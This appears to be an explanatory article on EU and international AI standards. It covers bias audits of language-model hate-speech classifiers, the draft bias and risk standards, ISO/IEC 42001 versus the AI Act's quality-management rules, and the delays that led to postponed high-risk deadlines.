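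In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used a method similar to the consortium's. They gave four language models 421 sentence templates, each in seven versions that differed only in the group named. On the full test suite, every model scored above 95% in balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hateful and harmless sentences. Yet two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

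The models also had to give reasons for their answers. One model missed hatred of women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it treated the sentence as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but recognised an attack on a group when the same words referred to other groups. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not close the gap.

Most differences in wrongful flagging of harmless sentences disappeared when only the identity word changed, so these four models seem largely free of the "I am Muslim" problem on this test. An auditor who measured only wrongful flagging would have passed all four and missed the gap for women.

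In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human ones and found large differences between groups. On a score that combines recall with the reliability of its "hate" labels, the model reached 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asians. The texts differed between groups, so harder examples may explain some of this gap.

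### The draft standard on bias and its critics

Wazir contributes to prEN 18283, the draft European standard meant to turn work of this kind into requirements, which may still change. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* gives its scope as the assessment and treatment of bias in AI systems. It covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias that results from algorithm design choices. The project began on 21 August 2024 in JTC 21's working group on engineering aspects, according to DIN.

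The scope explicitly includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by what they specified for the system. This wording leaves out the people whom the system judges. Mittelstadt takes it to mean that the standard will not decide in general which biases are unwanted, because that depends on what each system's provider or deployer wants. In the hiring example, an employer that specified 90% accuracy for both groups would have got what it specified. Wazir's own procedure would at least have required somebody to consider the applicants in group B. The committee chose the phrase, which does not necessarily reflect her own view.

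The provider's wishes are not the only limit, because the scope uses the word "includes" and places the unwanted bias in the context of the AI Act. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to look for bias in the data, including biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and a provider cannot escape this duty by specifying that the bias is wanted.

Critics doubt that a standards committee should go further and decide when a bias is too large. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt write that the committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle the question itself, but may find it impossible to get groups with opposed interests to agree. They also warn that the standard could be too vague to help a provider or too rigid for the variety of AI systems and social values.

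In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi report similar doubts from interviews with 50 experts about international standards for fairness in language models. One interviewee cited the American four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. In the hiring example, group B's rate is 44% of group A's, so the rule would flag it. But the interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours.

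EU law sets no numerical threshold for discrimination that a standards committee could adopt. FRA considers it clear that a rule which disadvantages 85% or 90% of users of a particular ethnicity raises a presumption of discrimination. Below that level, courts must examine the circumstances of each case.

These objections are stronger against a fixed threshold than against a required procedure. Some experts who spoke to Roberts and Ziosi thought that standards could offer technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position. A standard could require a provider to measure errors separately for each group, explain its choice of measure and record whom it consulted. That is close to what Wazir proposed in the interview. The provider could still make a poor choice, but it would have to document it.

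Under Article 77 of the AI Act, equality bodies designated by their governments can demand a provider's documentation, and can request a test of the system if the documents are not enough. Mittelstadt expects harmonised standards to determine much of what those documents contain. If the provider in the hiring example had recorded recall for each group, an equality body would see 90% for one and 40% for the other. If the provider had recorded only accuracy, the body would see 90% for both groups and would need some other reason to ask for a test.

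## International standards and European legal requirements

Of Wazir's two committees, SC 42 writes standards for the whole world and JTC 21 writes them for Europe. JTC 21's scope, which Portail Qualité reproduces, is to meet European market and societal needs and to support mainly EU legislation, policies and values. By July 2026 it had published 18 standards and had 35 in development.

Some people work in both committees. Kim Skov Hilding of Danish Standards, Denmark's standards body, was secretary of JTC 21 in 2024 and also a convenor, or group leader, in SC 42.

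A standard for worldwide use cannot simply repeat one region's law. The AI Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The law firm Freshfields points out that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI in an organisation, only requires the organisation to find out whether other rules contain such bans. That makes sense for a company in a country without a ban, but a company in the EU has to look up the law itself.

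CEN and CENELEC published SC 42's guidance on AI risk as a European standard, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, in February 2024, but its scope still describes guidance that any organisation can customise. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. The brief gives its authors' views, not the Commission's official position.

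### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation using the standard, and the effect can be good or bad. SC 42 used this standard as the basis for its guidance on AI risk. Article 3 of the AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

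The invented hiring system from the example on fairness shows the difference. It overlooks 60 of the 100 qualified applicants in group B, but only 10 of the 100 in group A. If the employer has 50 posts to fill, the 130 qualified people the system puts forward are more than enough. Suppose the system also saves the employer €40,000 a year in recruiters' time, and the employer estimates a 1% chance of losing a discrimination case that would cost €100,000. The expected loss is €1,000, so the employer can reasonably call the risk to its objectives small.

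A qualified applicant in group B has a 60% probability of being wrongly rejected, and the harm is the loss of a chance at a job. If several employers buy the same system, it may reject the same person each time. Neither the employer's savings nor insurance against lawsuits would reduce this harm, although insurance would reduce the employer's own risk. The company that sells the system could do a similar calculation with its sales and legal costs.

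Under ISO 31000, a company can choose to make the fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and the 60% would then count as a serious risk. Providers of high-risk systems do not have that choice under Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires them to identify and assess known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 9 also sets an order for dealing with these risks. The provider of the hiring system would first have to redesign it to overlook fewer people in group B, as far as technically feasible. It would then have to add controls for the remaining risks where appropriate, such as a recruiter who reviews rejections. It would also have to give employers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training. The provider must set the metrics and the thresholds for passing before it tests the system.

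The Commission described the gap in a webinar in May 2024. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) contrasts the Act's definition with one based on the effect of uncertainty, and lists several problems with ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001:

- their objectives and terms, including the definition of risk, differ from the Act's
- they concentrate on organisations and say little about products
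- they offer much guidance and few requirements
- they leave some of the Act's technical requirements uncovered

The JRC brief similarly explains that international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals.

However, international standards contain both ideas of risk, so this is not a dispute between ISO and the EU over the word's meaning. According to the Commission's slides, the Act's definition matches the one in ISO Guide 51, which deals with safety. SC 42 used the general management definition in its guidance. Product safety standards offered another model, but according to the JRC brief, they would need additions to cover software and fundamental rights.

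JTC 21 declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Its own draft risk standard, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. The Act's definition does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, but ETUC reported in February 2026 that the draft contains methods for judging whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level.

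### ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Much of the paperwork could look alike, but the two systems have different purposes.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and to show leadership in carrying it out. Freshfields finds no equivalent of these duties in the AI Act. Article 17 of the Act instead requires written policies, procedures and instructions that ensure compliance with the Act. These cover design control, testing and technical specifications before a sale, and monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents afterwards. They also cover data management, risk management,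 record keeping and communication with authorities throughout.

The Commission's slides take their meaning of "quality" from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, where the word refers to the level of safety and other public aims that a law pursues. A company cannot achieve quality in this sense just by meeting a specification it wrote for itself.

If the seller of the hiring system has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a customer knows that an auditor found a working management system. The certificate does not show that the seller tested this particular product for errors in group B, or that it will monitor for them after the sale in the way the Act requires.

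The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the same distinction. It accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up an AI management system, but finds that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality system in the Act. The Commission therefore requested a separate European standard, which became EN 18286. The JRC brief is slightly more favourable to ISO/IEC 42001 and suggests that the European standard could refer to some of its technical and organisational clauses.

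This could cause confusion, because CEN and CENELEC also put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry for direct adoption in early 2026. ETUC reported that they did not intend to make it a harmonised standard under the Act. A provider could therefore buy a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, follow all of it and gain no presumption of conformity. When a medical device maker asked how to prepare before the European standards were ready, Danish Standards recommended the ISO/IEC standards as guidance, with the same warning.

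### Wazir's record

Wazir has worked with international standards since before the AI Act became law. In October 2021, she and Martina Paul gave a talk that discussed standards in the context of world trade, including two World Trade Organization agreements, according to Plattform Industrie 4.0's *vertrauenswürdige KI* (2021). In her part of the talk, on trustworthiness, Wazir argued that AI is neither objective nor neutral, because people decide which kinds to develop and what they should do. She referred to an ISO overview of trustworthiness and the Commission's proposal for the Act, without contrasting them.

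In the podcast interview with MOSTLY AI, Wazir described the ISO groups as producing standards "which will hopefully then support the AI Act". The interview probably dates from early 2023, since she and her host discuss ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as a recent arrival. The EU institutions did not agree on the Act until December 2023, and JTC 21 had not yet decided against joint work on risk when she spoke. Her "hopefully" expressed some doubt, but the difficulty she went on to describe was that standards were "lagging behind" a much better funded technology.

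Most of the documents in her later slides are European. In *AI Act Readiness*, a talk in Vienna on 19 March 2026, Wazir (2026) matched the ten subjects of the Commission's request to 14 documents, some of which appear under more than one subject. Nine are labelled CEN/CLC, for the European bodies, and five are labelled ISO/IEC.

| Subject | European documents | International documents |
|---|---|---|
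| Risk management | Risk management | None |
| Data | Bias; datasets | None |
| Logging | Trustworthiness framework, part 1 | Logging |
| Transparency | Trustworthiness framework, part 1 | Transparency |
| Human oversight | Trustworthiness framework, part 1 | None |
| Accuracy | Trustworthiness framework, part 2; computer vision; bias | Metrics; language processing |
| Robustness | Trustworthiness framework, part 2 | Robustness |
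| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | None |
| Quality management | Quality management | None |
| Conformity assessment | Conformity assessment | None |

Every subject with an international document also has a European one, and six subjects have only European documents. The six include risk management and quality management, where the Commission and the JRC found the two gaps.

The mapping shows a division of labour. It is not a criticism of SC 42, and Wazir is not known to have criticised that committee in detail. She may agree with the JRC's objections, but she does not say so in the slides. She was also reporting the committees' work programme.

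Wazir's two international projects, on transparency and language processing, fall under subjects that the committees share. For transparency, the JRC brief described her planned international taxonomy as a possible "solid foundation", provided that it covered everything the Act requires, including information about risks to individuals and society. JTC 21 could then use the taxonomy's headings in a European standard that sets out what a provider must write down, and for whom.

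### The case for international standards

A company that sells the same hiring system in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo would rather test and document it once. The European Files argues that the long-standing agreements between the European and international standards bodies avoid duplicate work, lower barriers to trade and help global firms comply with different rules. Avoiding duplicate work would matter most to the small companies whose costs Wazir worries about, since they have the fewest people to maintain two sets of documents.

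European law also favours using existing international standards. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, those who write the standards are to take account of international AI standards that are consistent with the EU's values, fundamental rights and interests. The Commission says in its FAQ that it prefers international standards and reserves new European ones for cases where international ones do not fit the law. Before the Act was adopted, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (2023) that the international standards under consideration already covered part of its requirements.

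To keep most of the benefit, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that European standards import or cite international clauses wherever possible, and add precise text where EU law imposes a duty that has no counterpart elsewhere. Each clause should be traceable to the legal provision it supports. They warn that a vague link weakens the presumption of conformity and increases the risk of litigation.

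Logging is a good candidate for this approach because computers everywhere can record the time of an event and the version of a model in the same way. ISO/IEC led the work on a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European committee developed in parallel. ETUC expected it to support the Act's record-keeping rules at least in part, if the Commission approved. A clause on acceptable harm to job applicants is much harder to share, because countries give applicants different rights.

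Another objection concerns who takes part in writing ISO standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission (2025) whether it had concerns about JTC 21's reliance on these standards, given that small firms, academics and civil society have less representation at ISO. Adopting an ISO clause spares JTC 21 from debating it again, but some of the people it affects may have had no part in the original debate.

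### Late standards and new dates

The Commission first wanted the separate European standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The JRC brief attributes the early delays partly to disagreement in the committees about which projects to start and what they should cover.

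In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work, who would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, it would skip the formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. This saves time, but a standard may be published with a fault that a trade union or consumer group found during the enquiry.

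The boards wanted the standards by the last quarter of 2026. By late October, European Parliament Research counted one published harmonised standard, EN 18286, with the rest still in development. Wazir had estimated in a webinar on 28 May that the first full set would be available from 2027, according to Plattform Industrie 4.0. The webinar was probably in 2026, since Plattform Industrie 4.0's summary describes many documents as under consultation, and the first of the main drafts had not yet reached public enquiry in October 2025.

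The pressure for speed has also drawn attention to how the committees work. In October 2026, the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

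Partly because the standards were late, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If Wazir's estimate is right but the last standards arrive only in the second half of 2027, the seller of a hiring system will have at most about five months to apply them.

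In her March 2026 slides, Wazir also noted that many member states had not yet named their market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. She described a mixture of sector regulators, data protection offices and telecoms agencies with little expertise in AI, few resources and little infrastructure. She added "Und Artikel 77?" ("And Article 77?"), presumably asking whether the equality bodies and other rights authorities with access to providers' documents were better prepared.

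On 2 August 2026, the EU began enforcing the parts of the Act already in force, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Because the high-risk requirements were postponed, the authorities do not have to judge hiring systems against them until December 2027. Wazir observed that many companies were also waiting, but she saw a growing market for advice and tools for responsible AI, and testing and certification bodies building up a lot of expertise.

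Her slides also listed Article 4a, the Omnibus proposal's rule on data for bias testing. To compare errors between ethnic groups, a provider needs to know or estimate each person's group, but Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, generally prohibits using data on ethnicity. The original AI Act made a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems. The proposal extended it to other AI systems and to deployers, subject to safeguards. An employer could then itself use sensitive data to look for the gap between groups A and B, without having to rely on the seller's figures.
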